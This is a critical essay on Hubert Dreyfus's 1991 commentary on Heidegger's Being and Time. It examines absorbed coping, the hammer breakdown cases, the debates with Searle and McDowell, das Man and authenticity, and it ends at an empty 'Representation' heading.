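# Hubert Dreyfus's Being-in-the-World (1991) and the coping reading of Heidegger

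## The commentary and the philosophy it explains

Hubert Dreyfus's *Being-in-the-World* (1991) is a commentary on Division I of *Being and Time*, the main work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). Dreyfus taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, and was already known partly as a critic of artificial intelligence. He reads Heidegger as holding that people make sense of the world first through skilled, unreflective activity, and that mental representations come later and depend on that activity. This reading shaped how English-speaking philosophers and computer scientists used Heidegger.

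Dreyfus worked on two questions at once: whether Heidegger held a view and whether that view is true. He describes his twenty-five years with *Being and Time* as clarifying Heidegger's theses, "checking them against the phenomena" and defending them against rival positions. A page of the commentary may therefore be good philosophy but doubtful as a reading of Heidegger, or the reverse.

### The question of being

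Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) asks what it means for something to be, rather than what things there are or why there is anything at all. Heidegger thought that a stone, a hammer and a person have different ways of being, and he wanted to know what we understand when we understand each one. Mark Wrathall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* (2025), gives Heidegger's apparent answer as time, in the sense that our grasp of being has a temporal structure. Heidegger never finished the argument. About a third of the planned book came out, in two divisions, the first on everyday life and the second on death, authenticity and time.

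Dreyfus explains "being" as the intelligibility of things, the way they make sense to us. Wrathall's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports William Blattner's objection that this commits Heidegger to a form of idealism by definition, when he in fact argued for it. Kris McDaniel objects that if being were intelligibility, nothing could be without being intelligible to us, yet Heidegger says that some things do not depend on us. If Dreyfus's definition is right, the coping reading's study of the skills by which people make sense of things is already a study of being; otherwise, it needs an argument to connect the two.

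Heidegger's main opponents were René Descartes and his own teacher, Edmund Husserl. Descartes began with a thinking mind certain of its own existence, and left his successors to explain how the ideas inside it could be true of a world outside. Heidegger complained that Descartes concluded "I think, therefore I am" but never asked what kind of being the "am" involved.

Husserl's version was subtler. He worked on intentionality, the fact that a belief or a desire is always about something. I can believe that I am driving to work, want to be driving to work, and intend to be driving to work. These states share a content, which directs the mind at the same state of affairs under the same description. Husserl thought that one could "bracket" the world, setting aside whether it is as the mind takes it to be, and study the content that remains, though he did not think of this content as a picture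 standing between the mind and the thing. On Dreyfus's reading, Heidegger objects to separating the content from the world in this way. Heidegger accepts that human activity is directed at things, but denies that this directedness is fundamentally a property of mental states.

In Husserl's example, someone walks around a die, joins the successive views of it into one lasting object, and only then gives it the meaning "something to throw". Heidegger's example is someone using a doorknob to open a door. Heidegger thinks we ordinarily start with things that already have a use, and that the bare object is what remains when we stop using them.

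On Dreyfus's reading, Heidegger was trying to describe something more basic than a mind facing an independent world, in doing as much as in knowing. The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal instead read Heidegger as putting practice before theory, and asked whether Husserl or Heidegger had the idea first, since both were interested in practical activity after they met in Freiburg in 1916. Dreyfus calls the question interesting but irrelevant, because a mind that acts on an independent world is still a mind facing a world.

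*Being and Time* hardly mentions Husserl or intentionality. Dreyfus and the philosopher John Haugeland proposed in 1978 that one could nonetheless read it as a systematic critique of Husserl, and they found confirmation when Heidegger's lecture courses of the 1920s were published. In the 1927 course, Heidegger explicitly sets out to rethink intentionality. This is good evidence of what he had in view, but it also means that some of the clearest statements of the position come from outside the book. For example, the passage that Dreyfus treats as the most explicit account of Division I's fundamental point is from lectures of 1928.

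### A carpenter's workshop

One scene can illustrate most of Heidegger's basic terms. A carpenter is putting up shelves in a workshop. The hammer is for driving nails, the nails are for fixing boards to a wall, and the boards are for shelves. Without nails, boards and the practice of building, the hammer would be only a piece of wood with a metal head. Heidegger calls such things equipment, and he calls the web of uses and purposes in which each has its place significance. The carpenter ultimately does all this for the sake of something, such as being a carpenter. Dreyfus stresses that this is a way of understanding oneself that gives order to the rest, and not a goal, since nobody completes being a carpenter.

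While the work goes well, the carpenter attends to the shelves and hardly notices the hammer. The hammer is then *available*. Heidegger says in *Being and Time* that the less we stare at the hammer and the more we take hold of it and use it, the more we meet it as what it is. Such use has its own kind of sight, "circumspection", a looking around at what the job requires. He makes the same point about a room, which we meet first as equipment for living in and only afterwards, if at all, as a space between four walls. Dreyfus calls such smooth, undeliberate activity "absorbed coping".

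If the hammer turns out to be too heavy, it becomes *unavailable*, and the carpenter has to think about it. "Too heavy" describes the hammer in relation to this job and this person. Its weight on a scale, by contrast, is the same whoever uses it and whether or not anyone does. Considered as an object with properties like this, the hammer is *occurrent*, which is how the natural sciences consider things. Heidegger has no objection to the sciences, but he does object to philosophers who treat the occurrent object as basic and the hammer as that object with a use added on.

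Husserl tried to answer Heidegger in an unpublished note headed "This is against Heidegger". He argued that if one person uses a thing as a hammer and another uses it as a doorstop, what stays the same must be the thing itself, which theory tells us about. Dreyfus replies that Heidegger would grant that theory can consider the thing apart from its uses, but would deny that we can reconstruct a hammer from matter and a list of use-predicates. This reply seems right as far as it goes. Husserl's argument shows that something persists when the use changes, but it falls well short of showing that we understand that thing before we understand its uses.

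The carpenter is a case of *Dasein*, Heidegger's word for the human way of being. Jean-Paul Sartre and others took Dasein to be a conscious subject, which Dreyfus regards as the standard mistake. Haugeland, by contrast, counted General Motors and the city of Cincinnati as cases of Dasein. Dreyfus agrees with neither and compares the term to "human being", which can mean a person or the way of being that people share. The carpenter is "in" the workshop by being involved in it, as someone is in love or in the army. A plank is not in a box in this sense. *Being-in-the-world* is this involvement with things, people and practices, before anyone divides it into a subject and its objects.

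A carpenter also holds a hammer the way one holds a hammer. Heidegger calls this shared norm *das Man*, which Dreyfus translates as "the one". Division II is mainly about authenticity, in which a person owns up to their situation instead of merely doing what one does. The skills and norms together make up *the background*, which on Dreyfus's reading nobody can spell out completely.

### Five assumptions

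Dreyfus's introduction lists five traditional assumptions that, on his reading, Heidegger wants to clear away. Dreyfus partly updates the list, citing Jürgen Habermas, John Searle and cognitive psychology for views that Heidegger could have known only in older forms in 1927.

Explicitness is the assumption that we know and act by applying principles, and that getting clear about them therefore gives us better control of our lives. Heidegger doubts that we could make our everyday understanding fully explicit, or that we should want to. The skills we pick up by growing up in a society let us tell objects apart and understand ourselves as subjects, but only while those skills stay in the background. Dreyfus gives less support for the second doubt. He says that our actions would lack seriousness if all our presuppositions were clear to us, and supports this by quoting a line about decisions from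 one of Heidegger's later works.

Another assumption is mental representation, the idea that to perceive a thing or act on it, a person needs some content in the mind that directs them to it. Heidegger accepts that people have beliefs and desires, but he thinks these occur only occasionally and presuppose being-in-the-world. Dreyfus sees cognitivism as the latest and strongest form of the assumption because it turns representations into separate formal symbols for features of the world, which a digital computer could combine by rules.

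Someone who believes in mental representation can accept that we rely on a background of shared practices but argue that these practices must contain knowledge. If so, the practices rest on tacit beliefs, the skills follow tacit rules, and with enough patience we could write all of it down. Dreyfus calls this view theoretical holism and describes it as the position that consistent cognitivists, including Husserl, always fall back on. It is the assumption that matters most for artificial intelligence, since a programmer who wants to give a machine common sense this way needs a background that can be written down.

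Dreyfus contrasts this with the distance at which people stand to talk. Each culture has its own, and children pick it up without anyone teaching it or knowing that there is a pattern to teach. Anyone who tries to state the rule needs further rules for noisy rooms and for people with the flu, and then rules for applying those. I think the regress shows that stated rules never settle their own application, which makes it hard to complete the list. It does not show that nothing in a person's head represents the right distance. Dreyfus's explicit claim is more modest. He says that learning the practice changes the brain, but that we have no evidence or argument that rules or beliefs are involved.

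Detachment is the old belief that we find out how things really are by withdrawing from practical life. Plato turned the mind away from the everyday world of shadows, and Descartes prepared for philosophy by shutting himself up in a warm room. David Hume made strange discoveries in his study and forgot them when he went out to play billiards, which Dreyfus seems to count in favour of practical activity over detached reflection. The American pragmatists questioned this belief before Heidegger did, and Dreyfus thinks Heidegger quite likely knew of their work through the philosopher Emil Lask.

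Methodological individualism, last on the list, traces the meaning of a culture back to the activity of individual subjects. Heidegger starts from the culture instead. Dreyfus finds him close to Ludwig Wittgenstein here, since both sent philosophers back to everyday social practice. But Wittgenstein saw that practice as a hurly-burly that nobody should try to systematize, while Heidegger thought the background has a structure that philosophy can describe to people who already live in it. The coping reading therefore has to balance two claims, that the background has enough structure to describe in a treatise and that it can't be stated completely enough to give to a computer.

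### From lecture notes to a book

The commentary began in 1968 as a set of commercial lecture notes, transcribed from Dreyfus's Berkeley course on *Being and Time*. In 1975 he started circulating updated notes to students and anyone else who asked, and he revised them every year for ten years. By 1985 so many people wanted "The Heidegger Transcripts" that he decided to turn them into a book. He finished a first draft in time for a 1988 summer institute at Santa Cruz, supported by the National Endowment for the Humanities. He revised it once more after discussing it there and teaching the material in Frankfurt the following summer. MIT Press published the book in 1991.

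By his account, Dreyfus's decision to stop at the end of Division I was almost the only thing that stayed constant. He thought Division I was the most original part of *Being and Time*. He found Division II much less careful, with errors serious enough "to block any consistent reading", and he adds that Heidegger finished it hastily and published it to secure his post. Critics have objected to the omission. Dreyfus's book does include an appendix of nearly sixty pages, written with his former student Jane Rubin, on Søren Kierkegaard, the existentialist side of Division II and Heidegger's later thought. Dreyfus refers readers to Blattner's work for the hard chapters on time.

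Heidegger invented many of his own terms, so his translators have to decide what he meant. Dreyfus, Haugeland and Blattner agreed on replacements for much of the vocabulary in the standard translation by John Macquarrie and Edward Robinson (1962). They replaced "ready-to-hand" with "available" and "present-at-hand" with "occurrent". The new terms lose the reference to the hand in the German *zuhanden* and *vorhanden*, which the older ones kept, but they name two ways in which things can be intelligible, and Dreyfus understands being as intelligibility. They also changed *Seinkönnen* from "potentiality-for-being" to "ability-to-be" because they take *können* to signify know-how, which brings the coping reading into the English wording.

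Dreyfus's choice of "the one" for *das Man* is easier to defend. The usual translation, "the They", suggests a crowd that excludes me, but Heidegger means norms that apply to me as much as to anybody. Wrathall keeps Dreyfus's "availableness" and "occurrentness" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy but prefers "the anyone", because we do what anyone would do. Dreyfus had considered "anyone" and rejected it because it loses the sense of a norm. "One pays one's taxes" expresses a norm, even though anyone might try to cheat on them.

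Dreyfus says that he altered the standard translation where he could sharpen Heidegger's point, added italics to connect passages with his own argument, and in most cases removed some or all of Heidegger's italics. Readers should therefore be cautious about treating the quotations as independent evidence that Heidegger held the view Dreyfus attributes to him.

Richard Rorty, an American philosopher influenced by Heidegger, gave Dreyfus a central part in his account of how Heidegger came to be taught in the United States. Much of Dreyfus's influence came before the book, through the people he taught. His teaching assistants included Charles Guignon, John Richardson, Theodore Schatzki and Carol White, and he said in 1991 that many of them had become Heidegger scholars in their own right. Haugeland was his student and later his colleague. Blattner studied Heidegger as an undergraduate at Berkeley,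 then wrote a doctorate on temporality under Haugeland at Pittsburgh. In *A Reader's Guide to Being and Time*, his introduction for students, he credits Dreyfus's courses, Haugeland's supervision and a series of phenomenology meetings at Asilomar in California. The audience also extended well beyond philosophy departments. A Berkeley conference for the centenary of Heidegger's birth drew nurses, lawyers, management consultants and computer scientists, who discussed what Heidegger had done for their work.

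Dreyfus reports that he and Haugeland disagreed "almost totally" about the existentialist side of Division II, and that the book contains ideas that one or another of his former assistants had tried for years to talk him out of.

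## What descriptions of everyday skill show

Dreyfus argues that the coping view is true, whether or not Heidegger held it, mainly by describing people using things. In one example, a carpenter hardly notices his hammer. Another, which Ludwig Wittgenstein, Michael Polanyi and Maurice Merleau-Ponty also used, is a blind man with a cane. When the man is handed the cane and asked to describe it, he hefts it and says that it is light, smooth and about three feet long. Once he starts walking, he notices the curb instead of the cane. If the walk goes well, he may stop noticing the curb too and attend only to his conversation with a friend.

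On Dreyfus's account, a person absorbed in hammering is aware of the job but not of the hammer or of a self who is making the hammering happen. He quotes a rock climber who is too involved to feel separate from the climb, and the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and realized it only a moment later. Dressing, eating and getting around are mostly like this. Dreyfus suggests that philosophers have studied deliberate effort in such detail because it is the part of life that people notice.

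Dreyfus gives five ways in which coping without thought differs from the behaviour of a robot or an insect. The carpenter is aware of the workshop, though Dreyfus insists that this awareness is an openness to things and not a private inner experience. Coping also adapts, as when an expert typist strikes the next key from wherever the fingers are instead of returning to the home keys. It takes things in one way rather than another, so the same desk can be something to write on, to read at or to keep things in. People and higher animals startle when something goes wrong, because their activity is directed at what comes next. When coping becomes difficult, people start to pay attention and act deliberately, with a sense of effort and with expectations that can turn out wrong.

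A defender of mental representation could accept most of this list. Startle even seems to support the defender's view, since the easiest explanation is that the person expected something else. But Dreyfus reserves the word "expectations" for deliberate action. He thinks absorbed activity can be directed at the future without a goal in mind, as when a driver deep in thought arrives at the office and is surprised to be there.

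### When the hammer fails

Dreyfus accepts that people have beliefs, desires and plans. To find the point at which these become involved, he describes a hammer failing in increasingly serious ways, expanding what he admits is a sketchier account in Heidegger. While the hammering goes smoothly, the carpenter encounters only a job getting done, not an object with properties. Dreyfus says there is no subject at this stage, and so no mental content.

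Suppose the hammer is too heavy. The carpenter sees a meaningless object for a moment, then picks up a lighter hammer or asks someone for one. Dreyfus calls this malfunction. In his summary table, he groups it with more serious failures, in which the person is a subject with mental content. But in the text he says that help can restore the work too quickly for the carpenter to need a new stance. The account in the text seems more plausible, because carpenters change hammers without thinking.

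If there is no other hammer within reach, or the head comes off, the carpenter faces a temporary breakdown and has to go on deliberately or stop and plan. The carpenter now wants the nail to go in and tries to drive it in, so there is a subject with mental content. The carpenter also sees the hammer as too heavy for this job and notices that the nails are for holding up the shelves.

In a permanent breakdown, the carpenter cannot find the hammer, and the nails and boards lie about as if they had no use. The carpenter, still concerned about the shelves, may notice what the whole workshop was for, including the point of being a carpenter. Here too, Dreyfus finds a subject who has mental content but relies on a background that is not mental.

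Detached observation begins when the practical work stops. A scientist can find that the hammer weighs 500 grams and relate that figure to the law of gravity. The scientist encounters the hammer as occurrent and is also a subject with mental content, but still depends on skills of observing and experimenting. Beyond this, someone at rest may simply stare at the hammer. Dreyfus thinks philosophers got their isolated, self-sufficient subject by misdescribing this staring and then treating it as the normal case.

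The whole sequence depends on a difference between the hammer's weight and the carpenter's mental states. The hammer was too heavy before the carpenter noticed, but Dreyfus holds that the carpenter's beliefs and desires began only with deliberation. Jean-Paul Sartre had argued that we make a mistake when we treat the two alike, because the mental states we find on reflection then seem to have been at the edge of consciousness all along, causing what we did. Dreyfus asserts this difference more than he argues for it. A carpenter who reaches for the second hammer without thinking does just what someone who believed it was lighter would do, so we can't tell from a description of the reaching whether the carpenter had that belief.

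### Searle's interrupted agent

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, thought that everyday skilled action does involve mental states. He held that an action is a bodily movement caused by an intention. A person may form the intention beforehand, but need not. Someone who jumps up and paces while thinking has only an "intention in action", which accompanies the movement. Searle identified this intention with the experience of acting, which he said presents itself as the cause of the movement.

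Searle supported the view with two unusual cases. *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, by the philosophers Gehrman and Schwenkler, contrasts them with Dreyfus's examples. A man whose numb arm is held down may, with his eyes closed, have the experience of moving it although it stays still. If someone stimulates the man's motor cortex, his arm can move without that experience. So the experience and the movement can each occur without the other. Gehrman and Schwenkler think Dreyfus would answer that neither case resembles ordinary activity, in which what happens "in us" is not separate from what happens around us. This seems fair as a point about what is typical, but Searle needed only to show that the separation is possible.

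Searle's better objection is that people interrupted while acting without deliberation can usually say what they are doing, which he took as a sign that an intention had been guiding them. Dreyfus replies on Heidegger's behalf that the answer may be a rationalization after the fact rather than a report of an inner cause. He grants that the activity has a direction and can be divided into parts. A lecturer leaves home, drives to the campus, parks and goes to the office, and anyone can make sense of the morning in those terms. But Dreyfus sees no evidence that the lecturer must have these parts in mind during the drive.

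"Rationalization" is a poor word for most such answers. The driver who says "I'm going to work" is nearly always right, even before getting there, so something about the driver must make the answer reliable. It could be an unnoticed intention or a trained readiness that the driver puts into words only when asked. Bird realized only afterward that he had passed the ball, which shows that awareness can lag behind a purposive act. That is a problem for Searle if his account requires that people always know what they are doing, but it doesn't show what guided the pass.

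Masís's *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen* sets out the later replies, in which Searle said that Dreyfus had misunderstood him. He had been analysing the logical structure of action, which need not show up in experience. He added that writing a philosophical passage plainly involves believing it and wanting to say it. Dreyfus answered that Searle had described only effortful activities such as lecturing and writing. Searle's reply protects his logical analysis, but he had also said that there is a characteristic experience of acting, which is a claim about how things seem. If people drum their fingers through a dull lecture with no experience of causing the drumming, that claim is false or at least too general.

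Searle also thought it obvious that people who shift to a comfortable distance in a lift do so intentionally, since the movement is nothing like a contraction of the gut. This gives Dreyfus reason to distinguish coping from mere automatism. Gehrman and Schwenkler try to draw that distinction for him by comparing two drives to work. On Monday the driver is relaxed, has put the phone away, and changes gear smoothly. On Tuesday the same driver argues with a spouse by voice text, grinds the gears, and remembers an appointment across town only after arriving at the office. They count only Monday's driving as expert coping, because the driver's attention is not in the driving on Tuesday.

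Their distinction is sensible, but Dreyfus does not keep to it in his examples. The climber is fully absorbed in the climb, while the man with the cane is talking to a friend, and the driver who is surprised to reach the office was thinking about something else. People may lack a sense of themselves as the cause both when they give a task their full attention and when they give it hardly any, but a single explanation is unlikely to cover both cases.

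### Promises and rooms

Even when people use beliefs and rules, Dreyfus thinks these are not enough on their own. People who have learned to make promises do it without consulting a rule. If someone breaks a promise, people may bring up the rule that one must keep one's promises, but everybody understands that it holds only if all else is equal. "I was sick" and "I saw that keeping it would hurt you" can both be excuses. Defining these excuses would only add conditions with their own exceptions, as with the rule for how far apart to stand. In practice people stop adding conditions at some point, and Dreyfus thinks they can do so because they share a practice of promising that the rule does not describe.

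He concludes that the beliefs and rules of a deliberating person are not self-contained representations that one could describe without reference to the world. The example supports that conclusion well, but it gives less support to the further idea that the background is not mental. As Dreyfus acknowledges in a note, Searle agreed that intentional states make sense only against a background, and that the background is not a system of beliefs. But Searle still thought the background was in some sense mental.

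Dreyfus also claims that deliberation depends on everyday coping, but that coping does not depend on deliberation. He can imagine a simple culture in an earthly paradise whose members' skills fit the world so well that they never need to deliberate, whereas nobody could deliberate without being able to find their way around a familiar world. The American philosopher John Dewey, whom Dreyfus quotes in his notes, gives a reason for caution about this example. Dewey thought that something upsets the balance between a creature and its surroundings in every waking moment. If so, coping and adjustment to trouble may always occur together in human life as we know it.

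The background does more than help people apply rules. Heidegger says in his lectures that when we walk into a furnished room, we see the whole first, and the pieces of furniture stand out from it. Dreyfus explains this as a readiness we acquire through years of crawling and then walking around rooms. Entering a room activates our readiness to go round chairs or sit on them. In its most general form the readiness is always active, and he compares it to the way our eyes keep adjusting to the light. A carpenter can pick up a particular hammer only because they are already keeping their balance, avoiding the chairs and finding the way to the workbench, all of which Dreyfus calls "just more skilled activity".

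Searle called the background a set of capacities. Dreyfus objects that a capacity can go unused, while we exercise our familiarity with a room the whole time we are in it. He thinks Searle chose the term to avoid a problem. If orienting and balancing were actions, Searle's theory would require an intention in action to cause and guide them, which is hard to believe.

Dreyfus seems to be right about balancing, since a person standing at a bench is constantly making small corrections. The chairs are a less clear case, because being ready to walk round a chair if one is in the way looks very much like a capacity that the room has triggered, rather than an activity. Dreyfus needs it to be an activity because he wants the background to be a basic kind of intentionality, in which we actively open up a world, and not only a condition that allows ordinary intentionality to work.

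### McDowell on concepts in action

In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell argued that conceptual capacities are already at work in experience before we make any judgement. He thought perception could give us reasons for our beliefs only if it came in a form we could use in thinking. Dreyfus attacked this view in his 2005 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, calling it the "myth of the mental".

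Masís recounts the rest of the exchange in *The Battle of Myths*. Dreyfus compared rules to training wheels. Once a cyclist has learned to ride and the training wheels come off, nobody supposes the wheels are still there but invisible. Dreyfus thought that experts who give reasons for what they did are recalling rules they followed when they were merely competent. In the moment, they respond to what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, the possibilities for action that we perceive in things, such as walking on a floor. The world we perceive already means something to us, but Dreyfus held that it does so without concepts.

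McDowell replied in 2007 that he had never thought reason must stand back from the situation. He accepted affordances and skilled coping, and claimed only that in a rational animal affordances are also data for its rationality. He thought the idea that concepts would get in the way of bodily skill was Dreyfus's own myth, that of a disembodied intellect. Dreyfus regretted attributing such an intellect to McDowell, but still called conceptual thought the enemy of coping. He compared the coper to Merleau-Ponty's football player, who becomes one with the field, and said that people need to represent a goal only when things stop developing normally.

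Dreyfus and McDowell were partly arguing about what it means for a capacity to be at work. Joseph Schear pointed out that people can have a capacity all the time without exercising it all the time. Masís, who reports the point, gives the example of jumping, which people remain able to do while they are doing something else. McDowell can likewise say that rationality is present throughout skilled action without saying that experts monitor themselves as they act. Dreyfus's examples count mainly against such monitoring. Dreyfus complained that Searle reduced the background to a capacity, yet he treated McDowell's capacities as if people had to be exercising them constantly. McDowell, however, also says that conceptual capacities are "in play" in experience, which sounds like more than being available for use, and he needs to explain the difference.

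Joseph Rouse draws a distinction, which White reports in *Hubert Dreyfus*, that narrows the disagreement. Calling a performance conceptual can mean either that concepts actually operate in it or that we can properly judge it by rational norms. A chess grandmaster's account of seeing the right move at once bears on whether concepts operate. But we can still ask whether the move was good and what reasons there were for it, however the grandmaster came to make it. Dreyfus neither has nor much needs an argument against calling coping conceptual in this second sense.

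By 2013 Dreyfus was saying that there is no "I" in the background of absorbed coping. Dan Zahavi answered, in Masís's account, that if such coping is an experience, it must include some experience of oneself, and that otherwise it is only an automatic process. Dreyfus cannot easily accept that it is automatic, since he relies on awareness to distinguish coping from what a robot does. He would do better to deny only that people absorbed in coping are aware of themselves as causes, which is all that most of his examples suggest.

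### What goes unnoticed

Dreyfus concedes in 1991 that Heidegger has no conclusive argument against someone who thinks that coping follows unconscious rules. He also says that the descriptions do not prove that mental states are absent, but he thinks they shift the burden of proof to those who claim that such states are present. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, supposed that a person making a turkey sandwich forms beliefs about what will happen when the refrigerator door opens and how well turkey sticks to bread. According to Dreyfus, anyone who says this must hold that our way of being is "totally different from what it appears to be".

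This overstates what the experience shows. The person making the sandwich doesn't notice whether a belief about turkey is operating. As White observes, the traditional view can allow that concepts and deliberation are at work without our being fully aware of them. Dreyfus answers that people read unnoticed deliberation into expertise because they are already committed to the view that action involves deliberation. He may be right about why they believe this, but the belief could still be true.

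So the burden shifts for Searle's claim about the experience of acting, because people can check it against their own experience and often do not find what he described. It also shifts for anyone who assumes that what is true of deliberate action must be true of all action. It does not shift for a theory of unconscious representation, which makes no prediction about what people will notice, so their failure to notice anything is not evidence against it. That theory needs support of its own, but so does Dreyfus's alternative, on which past dealings have shaped dispositions that respond directly to the situation. By 2005 Dreyfus was making a stronger claim. Gehrman and Schwenkler summarize the address as holding that skilled coping involves no mental representation of its goals or of the features of the situation that bear on them, which no description of how coping feels could establish.

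Sean Kelly, a philosopher who studied with both Dreyfus and Searle, made a comparison that Gehrman and Schwenkler quote in support of Dreyfus. A child thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever the child looks. Similarly, we find an intention whenever we attend to our typing, and wrongly conclude that it was there when we were not attending. Kelly is right that the conclusion does not follow. But the child cannot learn by looking that the light is off, either, and adults know that it goes off only because they know about the switch in the door.

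## What Heidegger's text supports

Dreyfus is fairly open about how much of the coping view he had to supply himself. He admits that his account of deliberate action may look like "a forced reading", because Heidegger never explicitly tries, in the published part of *Being and Time*, to do justice to the traditional account of intentionality. The evidence that Heidegger meant to do so later is thin. In a comment on the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, Heidegger asks what it means for the will to "emerge" within consciousness, and on the book's last page he is still asking what positive structure the being of consciousness has. Dreyfus concludes that it is never clear how far Heidegger would have accepted an account of deliberate action like Searle's.

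Dreyfus also says that he gives the unavailable more importance than "the immediate text warrants", and that he has reordered Heidegger's three kinds of disturbance and interpreted them selectively. In section 16 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger says that all three bring out the occurrentness of the things we were using, which is a claim about how equipment shows up. The other half of Dreyfus's sequence, in which a subject with beliefs and desires gradually appears as the trouble gets worse, is mostly his own reconstruction. His wording reflects this when he writes that Heidegger's basic point "should be" that mental content arises whenever a situation calls for deliberate attention.

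Much of the missing support comes from Heidegger's lecture courses of 1925 to 1928. In 1925 he described Dasein as nothing but "concerned absorption in the world", though Dreyfus makes two cuts when he quotes this short sentence. In 1927 Heidegger said that self and world belong together in a single entity. These are his own words from the same period as *Being and Time*, so they are good evidence of what he was thinking. But the 1925 course was an early attempt at much of the same material. Where it is clearer than *Being and Time*, Heidegger may have been simplifying for students, or he may have changed his mind before publishing the book.

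In a review of *From Conventionalism to Social Authenticity*, a later book on "the one" (*das Man*), Moran (2018) gives Dreyfus's "original creative reading" most of the credit for the growth of interest in Heidegger, especially in the United States. Other Heidegger scholars have argued about how much of the reading comes from Dreyfus rather than Heidegger.

### The one

In a book published before Dreyfus's commentary, Frederick Olafson accepted that Heidegger wanted to avoid Husserl's route from my own world to a shared one. But he found nothing in *Being and Time* to explain why one person's understanding of a thing should depend on anyone else's. He thought a better theory would mention that other people have already used this thing as a hammer, and that I learned from them what it is for. Dreyfus replies that Heidegger held exactly this view. He blames the misunderstanding mostly on Heidegger,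 because he considers the chapter on "the one" among the most basic in *Being and Time* but also "the most confused".

Dreyfus traces Heidegger's confusion about the public to two influences. Dilthey thought that things make sense only within public, historical practices, and Kierkegaard thought that the public makes people banal and conformist. Heidegger, Dreyfus says, jumps between these ideas, sometimes within a paragraph. Dreyfus separates them as conformity and conformism. Conformity makes equipment possible. If some people at a meal used forks, others chopsticks and others their right hands, nobody could settle how to cut up the food or whether to put out plates or bowls. Conformism suppresses every difference in depth or importance. Dreyfus finds support for this separation in Heidegger's 1925 lectures, which kept the two issues apart, but by 1927 Heidegger may no longer have thought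 he could separate them.

Olafson and Taylor Carman argued over this account in 1994, with Carman on Dreyfus's side. Dreyfus sums up their exchange in *Interpreting Heidegger on das Man* (1995). Olafson took the one to be a distorted way of being with other people. Carman took it to be Heidegger's name for the social norms that make everyday life intelligible. Both accepted that Heidegger's descriptions of the one are inconsistent, and each acknowledged the other's reading was possible. Dreyfus proposed choosing the reading that identifies the phenomenon Heidegger was examining, describes it most consistently and fits the rest of Heidegger's book.

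The main passages are in section 27. Heidegger calls the one an "existentiale", his term for a basic structure of Dasein, and says that it belongs to Dasein's positive constitution. He also says that the one "articulates the referential nexus of significance". A mere distortion could hardly do that, so these lines are strong evidence for Carman. Dreyfus goes further in a gloss he inserts into the second passage, which says that the one supplies all the purposes for the sake of which people act. Heidegger says only that Dasein is for the sake of the one "in an everyday manner".

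Olafson can point to the same section, where Heidegger says that publicness obscures everything and that everyday Dasein has lost itself in the one and must first find itself. Section 26 may help him more, because Heidegger says there that the world is always shared with others and bases this on being-with, the general structure of relating to other people, without mentioning norms. Olafson can therefore say that being-with gives us a common world and that the one is what usually becomes of it. Heidegger is also inconsistent about whether the one or the authentic self comes first. In section 27 he calls authentic selfhood a modification of the one, but in section 64, in Division II, he calls the everyday self a modification of the authentic self.

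These passages rule out the view that the one is only a distortion. They do not show that norms, rather than being-with, make the world shared. Heidegger comes closest to saying this in the 1925 lectures, where he says that the common world is given first and identifies it with the one. But Olafson had asked for a reason, and the argument about forks and chopsticks is Dreyfus's, not Heidegger's. Dreyfus's reading is probably the better one by his own test, because it gives the chapter a substantial role in the book. But that test rewards consistency, so it tends to favour the interpreter who is more willing to tidy up an inconsistent text.

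### Authenticity and Division II

Travis Anderson and Daniel Dahlstrom both complained that Dreyfus neglects Division II. Dreyfus had conceded part of this in his preface, where he calls the chapters on time "an essential part of Heidegger's project". He left them out because they took Heidegger so far from everyday time that he could not interpret them to his own satisfaction. If time is Heidegger's answer to the question of being, a commentary without those chapters is incomplete, because it can't explain how the study of coping contributes to the answer. But the omission makes Dreyfus's account of Division I wrong only if Heidegger later changes the meaning of Division I.

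In Division II, Heidegger returns to everyday life to show its temporal structure. Dreyfus draws on these pages, though his subtitle mentions only Division I. His main quotations on deliberation come from section 69, well into Division II, as does the account of how a scientist stops seeing a hammer at its place on the bench and sees an object at a position in space. Dreyfus keeps these descriptions but leaves out most of the argument about time that Heidegger uses them to support.

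Authenticity is more of a problem for the 1991 reading. If publicness obscures everything, it presumably hides some clearer understanding. Dreyfus concludes that it hides only the fact that our practices have no foundation. People in the West, for example, tend to think that sitting on chairs is the healthy or civilized way to sit, when it is just what people there do. On this account, authentic people have no deeper understanding of the world, but take over the same roles as everyone else without supposing that God or human nature requires them. Dreyfus can cite section 27 for this, where Heidegger says that an authentic person has not become detached from the one. But Heidegger also calls everyday intelligibility "average", which, as Dreyfus notices, suggests that there could be a better kind.

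Carman took up a related difficulty in "Must We Be Inauthentic?" (2000), this time to correct Dreyfus. Heidegger uses "falling" for both our unavoidable absorption in the world and our flight from the unsettling fact that nothing grounds our lives. Dreyfus thought that Heidegger had conflated the two. If absorption is already flight, everyone is inauthentic by nature, and it is hard to see how anyone could become authentic. Carman instead explained the pull towards inauthenticity by our need to express ourselves in shared terms, which tends to make what we say generic. A person can resist this pull but not escape it. His explanation fits section 35, where Heidegger finds an average intelligibility in the language people speak, and it does not imply that everyone absorbed in an everyday task is fleeing something.

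Around the same time, Dreyfus gave up the view that everyday intelligibility is the only kind. He now thought that Division II describes people who understand their situation better than people normally do. His model was Aristotle's person of practical wisdom, on whom Heidegger had lectured in 1924 and 1925. Such a person sees what a particular case calls for, while most people apply a general standard. Heidegger says something very like this in section 60, where he writes that the one knows only the general situation and has no access to the particular situation a resolute person faces. This passage counts directly against Dreyfus's earlier claim that the one hides nothing except its own lack of a foundation.

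The revision improves Dreyfus's reading and keeps skill central, since it treats the authentic person as a kind of expert. But it doesn't account for everything in Division II. Heidegger's resolute person also faces death and is ready for anxiety, and a midwife could respond perfectly to every birth without having come to terms with death or anxiety. The revision also weakens Dreyfus's account of the one. He can still say that authentic people get their roles from the one, but if he also says that all intelligibility comes from it, he has to explain where the expert's better understanding comes from.

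### Representation

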